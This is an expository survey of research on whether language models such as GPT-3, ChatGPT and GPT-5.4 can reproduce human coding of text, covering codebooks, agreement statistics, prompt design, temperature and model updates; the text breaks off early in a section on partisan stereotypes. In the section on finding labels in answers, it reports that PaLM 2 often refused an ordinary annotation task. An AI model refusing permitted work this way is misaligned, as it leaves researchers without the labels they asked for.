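# Can language models replicate human coding of text? Results from GPT-3 onwards in linguistics and social science

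## How human coding works and how agreement is measured

Coding, also called annotation, turns text into data by giving each passage a label or score under written rules. Political scientists code news stories by policy topic, and linguists code utterances by what the speaker is doing, such as stating something or asking for information. A codebook defines each label and when to use it. Until recently, the coders were people, often undergraduate research assistants.

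In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could perform a task given short written instructions and a few examples. Researchers began to give it texts that people had already coded, along with some version of the rules those people had used, and counted how often its labels matched the human ones. For GPT-3 and its successors, agreement with human labels has ranged from no better than chance to as high as that between two trained people. To interpret these results, readers need to know how the human labels were produced and how much agreement to expect by chance.

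### Coding a newspaper headline

The front-page *New York Times* headline "House Panel Votes Tax Cuts, But Fight Has Barely Begun" comes from a dataset of 31,034 headlines published between 1996 and 2006. *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (Rytting, Sorensen and colleagues, 2023) later used this dataset to test GPT-3. The dataset exists because political scientists want to compare how much attention the press gives to topics such as the economy, crime and health. To do that, someone has to assign every story to a policy area.

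The *NYT Front Page Policy Agendas Codebook* (Boydstun, 2014) sets out the coder's job step by step. The coder reads the headline and the first three paragraphs, stopping there even if the topic is still unclear, and writes a short summary of the issue. The coder then decides whether the article belongs to a running storyline, such as a lobbying scandal or the aftermath of a hurricane, and gives it one numerical code for its main topic. Articles in the same storyline should nearly always get the same code, so if a storyline shifts from one topic to another, the coder has to go back and recode the earlier articles. The label on a headline can therefore depend on the article's opening paragraphs and on other articles in the storyline.

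The codebook runs to 87 pages because it has to settle hard cases. A story about a serial arsonist, for example, could go under fires or crime. Boydstun's rule of thumb is to choose the category an average reader would think of over breakfast, which here is crime. Same-sex marriage in the United States counts as a civil rights story, but in Canada it goes under international affairs. Coders file a Supreme Court decision on abortion under abortion, not the courts. Nobody could work all of this out from the category names, so a person or model that has seen only the names will get some of these cases "wrong" for reasons that have little to do with reading ability.

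Boydstun adapted the topic system of the Policy Agendas Project, which tracks what governments pay attention to. The project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has 20 major topics and 220 subtopics for American material. The international version, the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook*, has 21 major topics. The American rules place a general package of tax cuts under taxation, a subtopic of macroeconomics. They place a change to the tax deduction for home mortgages under consumer mortgages, because coders classify a policy by its substance and not by the instrument it uses. The tax headline therefore probably belongs under macroeconomics, but a coder would need to read the paragraphs below it to be sure.

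New coders at the Policy Agendas Project practise on material from earlier versions of the dataset until they match previous coders on about 95% of major topics and about 75% of subtopics. For most of the project's datasets, two people then code each item independently. They discuss any differences, and a third coder decides if they still can't agree. The final label goes into the dataset and becomes the reference label, or "gold label", that a model has to match when it is later tested on the same texts. The 75% threshold is useful context for a model's score, because the project accepts human coders who differ from earlier ones on about a quarter of subtopics.

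Researchers usually have two people code the same texts to find out whether the written rules produce consistent labels when different people apply them, as Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement*. If they don't, the researchers revise the rules and test again. Once the labels are consistent enough, a single coder can do the rest. The test only works if the coders haven't talked, because two people who settle their differences in conversation will agree perfectly, and their agreement is then no evidence about the codebook. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call such labels unusable for measuring reproducibility. Researchers should therefore compute agreement on the labels from before the discussion, even though the labels from after it are usually the better ones to keep.

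Many projects do less than this. According to *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, nearly every document in the Comparative Manifesto Project, a widely used source on the policy positions of political parties, was coded only once, by a single coder. Scoring a model against such labels compares it with one person's single reading of each document.

### Why researchers turned to language models

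Human coding is slow and expensive, and researchers had been trying to automate it for years before GPT-3. The simplest tool was the dictionary, a list of words whose presence counts as a sign of a topic or tone. Dictionaries work well only when the vocabulary is distinctive. For example, a list that uses "fire" to find stories about arson will also pick up a story about a baseball team that plans to fire its manager. Supervised classifiers, programs that learn the link between words and labels from examples, handle this better, but human coders have to label the examples, often thousands of them. A researcher with a few thousand survey answers who must hand-code most of them to train the classifier saves little work.

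A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. In an example from Rytting and colleagues, a model that has just processed "Will you please" might give "go" a high probability and "fruit" a low one, while after "Will you eat" it might do the reverse. Coding can take the same form. If the text so far is a list of policy topics, a headline and an arrow, the most likely continuation is the name of a topic. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe this as a constrained form of text completion and caution that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label.

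The approach was attractive because it needed few labelled examples. Developers had already trained the model on an enormous amount of text, so the researcher could give it instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) or add a handful of labelled cases (few-shot prompting). This made automated coding practical for small projects, provided that the model's labels were good enough.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

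The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the number of texts on which two coders chose the same label, divided by the total number of texts. When one coder is the reference, people usually call this figure accuracy. It is easy to understand and fine as a first look when the labels are about equally common. But it is a poor basis for comparing studies, because the amount of agreement expected by chance differs between them. Two coders who pick at random between two equally likely labels will agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio point out that if 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests, two coders who guess in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

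Cohen's kappa, written κ, removes the part that luck would explain:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa divides the agreement two coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The agreement expected by chance is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of texts to which the first coder gave it by the share to which the second coder gave it, then adding up the products. Kappa suits two coders who assign unordered categories.

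A small example shows how much difference the correction can make. A human coder and a model each read 100 texts and mark the ones that contain a populist statement. Each marks 10 texts, but they have only 1 in common. Each therefore marks 9 texts that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 81. They agree on 1 + 81 = 82 texts, or 82%.

Now suppose that both coders had chosen their ten texts at random. The chance that both mark a given text is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and the chance that neither does is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Expected agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. The coders agree on 82% of the texts only because most texts lack the feature and both coders mark few.

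Suppose the overlap rises to 7. The human alone marks 3 texts, the model alone marks 3, and neither marks 87, so the two agree on 94. Each still marks 10, so expected agreement stays at 0.82, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.67. Percent agreement has risen by only 12 points, while kappa has risen from 0 to a level that many researchers would publish.

A model that marks no text as positive will agree with the human on 90 texts out of 100. This is higher than the first model's 82%, but the model has found none of the 10 positive texts, and its kappa is also 0.

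In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) had four leading models label people's comments on insecure computer code, for example by whether the comment mentioned a possible attack. Useful labels of this sort apply to only some of the comments, so "no" is often the right answer. Accuracy was above 75%, but correcting for chance cut it to about half that.

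### Measures for more coders, for scales and for rare labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders with unordered categories. For each text, it takes the share of coder pairs that agree. If two of three coders call an utterance a statement and the third calls it a request, one of the three pairs agrees, so the text scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all texts. Expected agreement is calculated by pooling all the coders' labels, squaring each label's share of the pool, and adding up the squares.

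The pooling makes Fleiss' kappa slightly different from Cohen's, even for two coders. The difference is easy to miss because authors often write just "kappa". It matters most when a model uses a label far more often than the human does. If the human marks 10 texts out of 100 and the model marks 40, including all of the human's 10, they agree on 70% of the texts. Cohen's kappa is then 0.29 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20.

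Both kappas count every disagreement as equally bad. On a five-point scale of how coherent an answer is, though, a 4 against a 5 is a quibble and a 1 against a 5 is a failure. Krippendorff's alpha, or α, handles this by working with disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To compute Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher chooses a distance for each pair of labels. For numerical scores this is normally the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. Alpha works with any number of coders and allows for texts that some coders skipped, which makes it the most flexible measure in common use. When labels are unordered and all equally far apart, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. But Artstein and Poesio stress that different distances give different alphas for the same data, and that alpha is hard to interpret when there is no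 natural distance between two labels.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the other standard choice for numerical ratings, and psychologists in particular rely on it. It compares how much scores differ between texts with how much they differ between coders who rated the same text. In the version for studies where different people rate different texts,

ICC = (variation between texts − variation within texts) / variation between texts

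where each "variation" is a mean square from an analysis of variance. This formula gives the reliability of the coders' average score, and an average steadies as more people contribute to it. If single coders have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of four has 0.80. So an ICC of this kind normally rises when a researcher adds any coder who is as good as the others, and a reader has to know whether a reported figure describes one coder or a panel. Some versions also forgive a constant offset: a coder who scores every text one point too high loses nothing.

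Computer scientists more often report macro-F1, which treats the reference labels as correct. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels. A rare label counts as much as a common one, so the measure suits tasks where the rare cases are of most interest.

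With an overlap of 1 in the 100-text example, F1 is 2/20 = 0.10 for the positive label and 162/180 = 0.90 for the negative label, so their average, macro-F1, is 0.50. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the last row below.

| | Overlap of 1 | Overlap of 7 | Model marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 82% | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.005 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
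| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The macro-F1 expected by chance varies with the number of labels. Random guessing scores about 0.50 with two labels and about 0.05 with twenty equally common ones. A macro-F1 of 0.40 is therefore poor on a yes-or-no task but fairly good on a codebook with twenty topics.

### How high is high enough?

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. The best-known scale comes from the biostatisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair", from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, was stricter. He considered values above 0.8 good and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". For intraclass correlations, Rytting and colleagues cite a scale in which values below 0.5 are poor,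 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

The kappa of 0.67 from the example is therefore "substantial" to one reader and barely usable to another. Neither is wrong, because no theorem determines the cutoffs. Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art".

The same band can also cover different error rates, because kappa depends on how often coders apply a code. Six disagreements in 100 texts give a kappa of 0.67 when each coder marks a tenth of the texts, but 0.88 when each marks half. Kappa is also imprecise in small tests. When each coder marks only ten texts, one more text marked by both raises kappa from 0.67 to 0.78. The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.93 around that 0.67, which runs from "moderate" to almost perfect. Showing that kappa is above zero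 doesn't help much either, since researchers need coders to do more than beat chance.

A good overall score can also hide part of the data where the labels are unreliable. Artstein describes a project in which four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that tried to answer the question, but 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the material. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent, but they could not reliably tell a better evasion from a worse one.

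A more defensible approach, which Fang and colleagues recommend, is to set a target before running the model and justify it by what the labels are for, such as comparing two groups. They also warn against expecting near-perfect agreement from a model where human experts reach only moderate agreement, which is common.

### Agreement is not validity

A procedure is reliable if it gives the same result when applied again, and valid if it measures what the researcher cares about. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with two thermometers. The mercury thermometer is more reliable than the infrared one because its readings vary by 0.1°C rather than 0.4°C. It would still be more reliable if its scale were printed three degrees too high, even though every reading would be wrong.

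Two coders may agree on the same wrong code because they share a prejudice, and a model that has learned that prejudice from its training text will agree with both. Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance, so it doesn't correct for shared errors.

Codebooks sometimes include rules whose purpose is to make coders agree. When an item splits evenly between two major topics, the Policy Agendas Project has coders choose the one with the lower number, so a hearing that gives equal weight to drinking water (701) and hydroelectricity (802) is coded as drinking water. The project calls this rule arbitrary, and the resulting agreement reflects nothing about the hearing's content. The Maxwell School's *Training Module 1* (2025), a course for users of the same system, explicitly puts reliability ahead of "absolute validity" because consistent codes keep the data usable over time. That is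 sensible for tracking trends across decades, but a model that scores well on such labels does so partly because it has learned the convention.

When a single coder's labels are the reference and the model disagrees with them, either could be wrong. A model that labelled every text correctly would score only 90% against a coder who mislabels one text in ten, while a model that copied the coder's mistakes would score 100%. A second coder working independently helps to reveal such mistakes, but not a bias that both coders share.

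Even flawless labels can be valid for one purpose but not another. Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), in *Attention, Content and Measurement*, defend the policy topic codes as a measure of attention, meaning which issues politicians and others discuss, but object to using them as a measure of what policies do. A government can talk about an issue for months to appear active, or pass a far-reaching law with hardly any debate. If a model matched the human topic codes on every headline and hearing, with a kappa of 1, a researcher who used its output to study the effects of policy would still be measuring attention.

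## From codebook to label: prompts, settings and repeatability

To get a label from a language model, a researcher turns the codebook into a prompt, adds a text, runs the model and converts the output into one of the permitted labels. Codebooks written for people don't cover most of the choices this involves, such as how much randomness to allow or what to do with an answer that isn't a permitted label. Some of these choices hardly matter, but others can nearly triple the share of texts that get a particular label.

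### What goes into the prompt

Rytting and colleagues' prompt for the *New York Times* headline about tax cuts began with an instruction to use only the categories that followed. It then listed 28 policy areas, starting with Macroeconomics, and gave three example headlines, each followed by an arrow and its category. For instance, a headline about Iran refusing American relief was labeled International Affairs and Foreign Aid. The last line was the tax headline and an arrow with nothing after it. The researchers left out all the codebook's definitions and rules for hard cases because they wanted to see how little guidance GPT-3 needed.

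GPT-3 then computed a probability for every token that could follow the last arrow, and the researchers took the most probable one as the label. Since they looked at only one token, each label had to begin with a different token. They could not have used both "very positive" and "very negative", for example, because both begin with "very".

Label names also mattered. GPT-3 did significantly worse when choosing between "yes" and "no" than between descriptive labels such as "extreme" and "moderate". When a yes-or-no question was unavoidable, answer options that repeated the question helped, such as "Yes, mentions personality or character traits".

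Other details made less difference. Rytting and colleagues put the categories in quotation marks, swapped the arrows for slashes, moved the line breaks and rephrased the instructions. These changes shifted the probabilities for individual headlines, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. Performance was much better with one labelled example than with none, but using more than two or three added little.

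Prompts with similar accuracy can still produce different labels, though. Two prompts that each produce the correct label for 55% of the headlines could, in principle, agree on as few as 10% of them.

### Correcting for labels the model favours

A language model may give some labels a high probability whatever the text is about, for example because their first words are common. Rytting and colleagues corrected for this with a step called calibration. They ran GPT-3 on a small balanced sample, with equal numbers of texts from each category, and measured how much probability each label received overall. For a new text, they divided each label's probability by that label's usual weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

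calibrated probability of a label = (p / b) / (sum of p / b over all labels)

Here p is the label's probability for the new text and b is its average probability over the balanced sample.

Suppose there are only two labels, economy and defence. For a new headline, the model gives 0.45 to economy and 0.35 to defence, and the remaining 0.20 goes to words that aren't labels. Without calibration, the label is economy. But on the balanced sample, the model gave economy 0.30 on average and defence only 0.10. Dividing the headline's probabilities by these averages gives 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 for economy and 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5 for defence. Dividing each result by their sum, 5, gives calibrated probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70, so the label changes to defence.

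Calibration raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and the study's conclusions were much the same without it. The gain may not carry over to a real archive. Rytting and colleagues tested GPT-3 on balanced samples, such as 20 headlines from each of the 28 categories, where every label is equally likely to be correct. In ordinary newspapers some topics are far more common than others, so some bias towards those topics may make a model more accurate.

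### Finding the label in a written answer

Chat models such as ChatGPT write an answer, and a program then has to find the label in it. The standard prompt in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (2023) describes the model as a classifier that gives brief answers, then lists the classes and asks for the single label that fits best. Many later prompts also specify the answer's format. The prompts in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) first define the concept, then list the permitted responses and ask for the answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read without searching through sentences. Any examples come next, followed by the text to be coded.

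A model's answer can still be unusable. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, searched each answer for the labels on their list and accepted it only if they found exactly one. They tested GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), Google's PaLM 2 and a small open model, Falcon-7B. PaLM 2 returned "negative" on a scale that offered only "very negative" and "somewhat negative". Falcon-7B returned "Mike Pence is a hypocrite" instead of a label for how one tweet responded to another.

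When a model gives no valid answer, a researcher can rerun the case, drop it or count it as an error, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Atreja and colleagues scored only the valid answers. On that basis, PaLM 2 was the most accurate of the three models at identifying how news headlines framed a story, at 62% against 61% for ChatGPT. But PaLM 2 often refused the task, and only about a fifth of its answers were valid. If invalid answers count as errors, its accuracy falls to about 13%, and ChatGPT's to about 57%.

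Long label lists seem to make the problem worse. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test with scrambled definitions, in which a small Mistral model gave invalid answers for 8.6% of texts when choosing from 49 labels and about 1% when choosing from 8 or 12.

Comparing only the probabilities of the labels, as in the calibration step, avoids invalid answers. But it also assigns a label to every text, even when the model gives all the labels a low probability.

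### Giving GPT-3 an expert codebook

In *Supporting Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 category names along with descriptions from a codebook that psychologists had written to study children's curiosity. GPT-3 then labelled 668 questions in French. Neither the questions nor the codebook had appeared online, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the labels.

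The psychologists had coded each question for complexity and syntactic structure. The complexity code separates requests for a simple fact ("How big is a dinosaur?") from requests for an explanation ("Why were dinosaurs so big?"). The syntactic code has four categories, based on whether the question contains a question word, where that word appears and whether the word order is interrogative.

Xiao and colleagues arranged the same material into two kinds of prompt. The codebook-centred prompt gave the code, its description and then examples, in the order a person would read the rules. The example-centred prompt gave a question, then the reason it belonged under its code. They also varied the number of examples per code (none, one or five).

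| Cohen's kappa | GPT-3 and the experts' final labels | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question complexity | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Syntactic structure | 0.38 | 0.90 |

GPT-3 fell well short of the experts in coding both the complexity and the syntax of questions. The gap was much larger for syntax, even though the experts coded syntax slightly more consistently than complexity. Language may explain part of this difference. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-3 translate the French questions into English before coding their complexity, but left them in French for syntax because translation would have changed the word order.

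Codebook-centred prompts did better than example-centred ones. Adding the first example for each code helped most, and five examples did about as well as one. Rytting and colleagues had found much the same with headlines, so researchers using GPT-3 had little reason to write long lists of examples.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Xiao and colleagues set GPT-3's temperature to 0, which they said guaranteed that others could reproduce the results. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which favours the likelier tokens. At 0, it always chooses the most probable token.

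If a model gives one label a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, two runs at temperature 1 will agree on a label 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from two coin tosses. At temperature 0.25, the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and the runs will agree about 72% of the time. Temperature hardly matters for a text where the model gives one label 0.99, so the labels that change between runs are mainly those of borderline texts.

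*Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (Reiss, 2023) measured how much this matters. GPT-3.5 had to decide whether each of 234 German website texts was news. Reiss wrote ten versions of the instructions and ran each version on each text ten times at temperature 0.25 and ten times at temperature 1. The 46,800 requests cost $152.

Krippendorff's alpha between identical requests was above 0.9 at the lower temperature. At the higher one, alpha between single runs was below Krippendorff's standard of 0.8. It reached 0.85 only when Reiss compared the majority label from five runs with the majority label from five others. Taking the majority label from ten runs also raised alpha between the two temperatures to 0.91, from 0.75 for single runs.

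Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, cite experiments that ran the same prompts on the same texts 30 to 50 times and found that 8% to 12% of the labels changed between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so results can differ slightly when the hardware changes the order of the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks.

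This noise matters when a researcher compares two prompts whose accuracy differs by only a few points. Çelebi and Penczynski use McNemar's test, which uses only the texts labelled correctly with one prompt but not the other. If there are 40 such texts, a 20 to 20 split gives no sign that either prompt is better, while a 35 to 5 split would be hard to explain by noise.

### A model can agree with itself and not with people

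Low randomness makes a model's labels more consistent, so it can look like a very reliable coder even when its labels are wrong. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that, on every task tested, ChatGPT's labels from repeated runs matched each other more often than trained annotators' labels did.

In *When Qualitative Research Meets Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present QualiGPT, a program they built to send researchers' texts to OpenAI's models with ready-made prompts for qualitative analysis. In one test, two research assistants and GPT-4 each coded 200 messages from an online forum for software developers, using a codebook with 54 labels.

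| Coders | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three separate runs of GPT-4 | 0.87 |
| The two research assistants | 0.73 |
| Both assistants and GPT-4 together | 0.46 on average |

The last figure overstates GPT-4's agreement with the two assistants. It is a Fleiss' kappa for all three coders, so it includes the assistants' good agreement with each other. If the group kappa is roughly the average of the three pairwise kappas, GPT-4's agreement with each assistant was only about 0.33.

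The assistants had an advantage because the codebook came from their own earlier coding and their discussions of it. They may have shared an understanding of the labels that the written codebook didn't fully convey. That would help explain the gap, but it doesn't make GPT-4's labels more usable. Zhang and colleagues take the 0.87 as a sign that language models may one day match or surpass human consistency in coding. In this test, GPT-4 was already more consistent than the assistants but still disagreed with them about a large share of the messages.

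### Small changes to the prompt

Reiss also compared the labels produced by the ten versions of the instructions, and agreement was much lower. Two versions were identical except that one asked ChatGPT to "classify" the text and the other to "rate" it. Alpha between their labels never rose above 0.6, even with majority votes over ten runs. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha for single runs averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70.

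Reiss nevertheless regards randomness between identical runs as the more important problem, because a researcher can choose one wording and stick to it. This makes the labels more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the wording was a good one, and nine others that seemed just as reasonable would have produced different data. Majority votes remove chance variation but not the effect of the instructions.

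The study was limited by its website texts, which were cluttered with menus and links. Reiss also measured only consistency, so it is unclear which instructions gave better labels. A few of the least consistent prompts gave much more consistent labels with GPT-4.

Atreja and colleagues did compare their labels with human ones, in a much larger experiment. They varied four features of the prompt: whether it defined the labels, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or short. Combining these gave 16 prompts. Their three models applied them to toxic comments, film reviews, replies to rumours and news headlines, for a total of 362,928 annotations. (The film reviews had only eight prompts, because no definitions were available.)

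Asking for numerical scores usually gave worse results. ChatGPT's accuracy on replies to rumours was 70% when it gave labels and 53% when it gave scores. Adding definitions to the prompt raised its accuracy on news headlines from 53% to 68%, but did not improve its accuracy on replies to rumours.

The most worrying result came from asking ChatGPT to explain its labels, which many researchers would think harmless. When it labelled film reviews without giving explanations, it called about 20% of them neutral, close to the human coders' 18%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the neutral share rose to 54% and accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. Anyone using these labels to measure public opinion would have reported very different results depending on whether the prompt asked for reasons.

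One response is to use several prompts. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt four times and averaged the results over the five versions. Averaging gives a fairer estimate of how well a model does with a typical prompt. A researcher who needs one label per text could instead take the majority label across the versions, at five times the cost of using one prompt.

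### Detailed codebooks and newer models

Much of this evidence comes from short prompts and models now several generations old. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether the problems persist when a newer model gets a full codebook. In March and April 2026, they sent about 703,000 requests to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, and a large and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

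The texts came from economics experiments in which people played games for money and sent each other messages. One codebook separates promises from empty talk. The other two grade how many steps ahead a player is thinking, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in a set of coordination games. Economists call this level-k reasoning, and it is probably rare in the ordinary text that models are trained on.

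To turn the codebooks into prompts, the researchers removed material that only a human coder needs, such as greetings and payment details, and kept the rest almost word for word. They split the remaining text into sections that they could shorten or leave out. The shortest prompts had only a one-line description of the categories. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy with different combinations. "Reasoning" means that the model generated intermediate steps before answering, with reasoning set to high.

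| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One-line description, with reasoning | 82.7% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| One-line description and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full codebook | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook, with reasoning | 73.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

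The full codebook raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the two strategic tasks but made almost no difference on promises, presumably because GPT-5.4 could already recognise a promise reasonably well. The codebook's 21 examples were what helped on that task. Reasoning could not replace the missing rules. It made results with the one-line prompt worse in the voting game, and it brought no significant improvement on any task once the full codebook was in place.

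The other models were less accurate. With the full codebook and examples, the large Qwen scored between 78% and 87% on the three tasks, and the two small models between 68% and 83%.

How the researchers presented the codebook mattered much less than what it said. With the full text in the prompt, changing headings and bullet points into plain prose had almost no significant effect on any model. Telling GPT-5.4 that it was an expert in behavioural economics had no significant effect by itself, although a sentence naming the kind of game sometimes added about 3 points. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point when the prompt included no examples. Formatting affected the small Qwen model more when it was given one-line prompts, but the same change could help on one task and hurt on another.

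Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording comes mostly from prompts with too little information or models that are too small. They build on *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), which compared bare cues of about five words with instructions of about 25 words that listed the labels. Predictions from the bare cues were close to chance, so almost any change could shift them. Reiss's result fits this account reasonably well, since nine of the ten instructions were short and the model was GPT-3.5.

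These accuracy figures are probably higher than most projects should expect. They are percent agreement, with no correction for chance, and the test included only messages on which both human coders had agreed. On the promise task the coders' alpha was just 0.48 before they resolved their differences, so the test probably left out many of the hardest messages. Çelebi and Penczynski also describe their material as a best case, because the players wrote within fixed rules and the researchers could describe the whole situation in the prompt.

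McLaren and colleagues found a much less consistent pattern in political texts, where the usual advice on prompting helped some models and harmed others. They tested six open-weight models on debates in the Council of the EU, speeches in the European and New Zealand parliaments, and American economic news. Their prompts also contained definitions from codebooks, which they fixed before testing.

Adding examples to the prompt raised the macro-F1 of DeepSeek R1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on sentences about the effects of climate change. But it slightly lowered the average scores of GPT-OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without examples. On the same climate task, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its score from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to work step by step raised it to 0.64. The step-by-step request lowered DeepSeek R1's score on coding economic news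 from 0.71 to 0.47.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. McLaren and colleagues used older models with compressed weights, and even the largest was much smaller than the large Qwen 3.5. They also ran their models at temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but a drop from 0.57 to 0.23 is too large to dismiss as noise. A researcher with a detailed codebook and a leading model probably doesn't need to worry about bullet points. With a smaller model or messier texts, the only way to know whether a prompt works is to check the model's labels against human labels.

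If a researcher keeps revising the prompt until the model's labels match a set of human labels, the final score is partly a result of fitting the prompt to that set. McLaren and colleagues recommend reporting the score on texts that played no part in the revisions. Researchers can instead give the model the human codebook unchanged, which also makes the comparison with human coders fairer.

### When the model changes

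Even a carefully tested prompt can produce different results after a company updates its model. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that ChatGPT has changed without notice and given different results for the same instructions. Researchers can request a fixed version through OpenAI's API, but the company withdraws these versions after a relatively short time. It has since retired the GPT-3 models used in the early studies, so nobody can rerun those studies exactly. Fang and colleagues point out that recording the version and the prompt helps, but doesn't restore access to a retired model.

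Updates can also distort comparisons over time. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) notes that a model may do better on tweets that were in its training data than on newer ones. A rise in measured hostility from one year to the next could then come partly from the model. The paper suggests using a frozen copy of one version throughout.

Çelebi and Penczynski think the danger is smaller than critics suggest. In their view, replacing a retired model does no more harm than replacing a research assistant who has graduated. They gave the same texts to three generations of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Alpha between successive generations was about 0.9 for promises and between 0.84 and 0.88 for the voting game. The models agreed with each other much more closely than the two human coders of the promises did, and the newer models were also more accurate.

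That is reassuring for detailed codebooks, but it may not hold elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o in their 54-label task, kappa among two humans and the model fell from about 0.46 to 0.38.

A safer option is a model whose weights anyone can download and keep. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) proposes running one alongside the commercial model. If the two perform equally well, to within statistical error, other researchers can still reproduce the annotations after the company withdraws its model.

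A model's name may not be enough to identify it. McLaren and colleagues noticed that the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did better than several larger ones. DeepSeek had built that version on Meta's Llama and most of the others on Alibaba's Qwen, but this wasn't clear from the model names in their software. They recommend that researchers report the exact version and size of the model, any compression of its weights, the full prompt, the temperature and related settings, and how they chose the examples.

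All this allows someone else to repeat the procedure, but it doesn't show that a slightly different procedure would lead to the same conclusion, which Çelebi and Penczynski treat as a separate requirement. A downloaded copy of the small Qwen might give nearly the same labels every time for the same prompt, but different labels if a colleague rewrote the instructions. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to such changes, but researchers cannot keep a copy of it.

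## First replications with GPT-3: partisan stereotypes, policy topics and survey answers

Political scientists first tried GPT-3 as a coder on texts ranging from four-word descriptions of Republicans to summaries of congressional hearings. Rytting and colleagues chose four datasets that differed in subject, text length and type of label, to find out where the model would fail. On three of them, GPT-3 did about as well as the people they hired, most of whom had little training. It did worse on the fourth, where the human coders had trained intensively.

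### Stereotypes of Republicans and Democrats

A 2016 survey asked Americans to list four words or phrases that described typical supporters of each party. Rytting and colleagues recruited 2,873 people through Lucid, an online survey platform, to code 7,675 such descriptions, some of which GPT-3 had written for an earlier study. At least three people, given minimal instructions, judged how positive and how extreme each description was, and whether it mentioned personality traits, policy issues or social groups. GPT-3 then did the same coding, with two labelled examples in each prompt.

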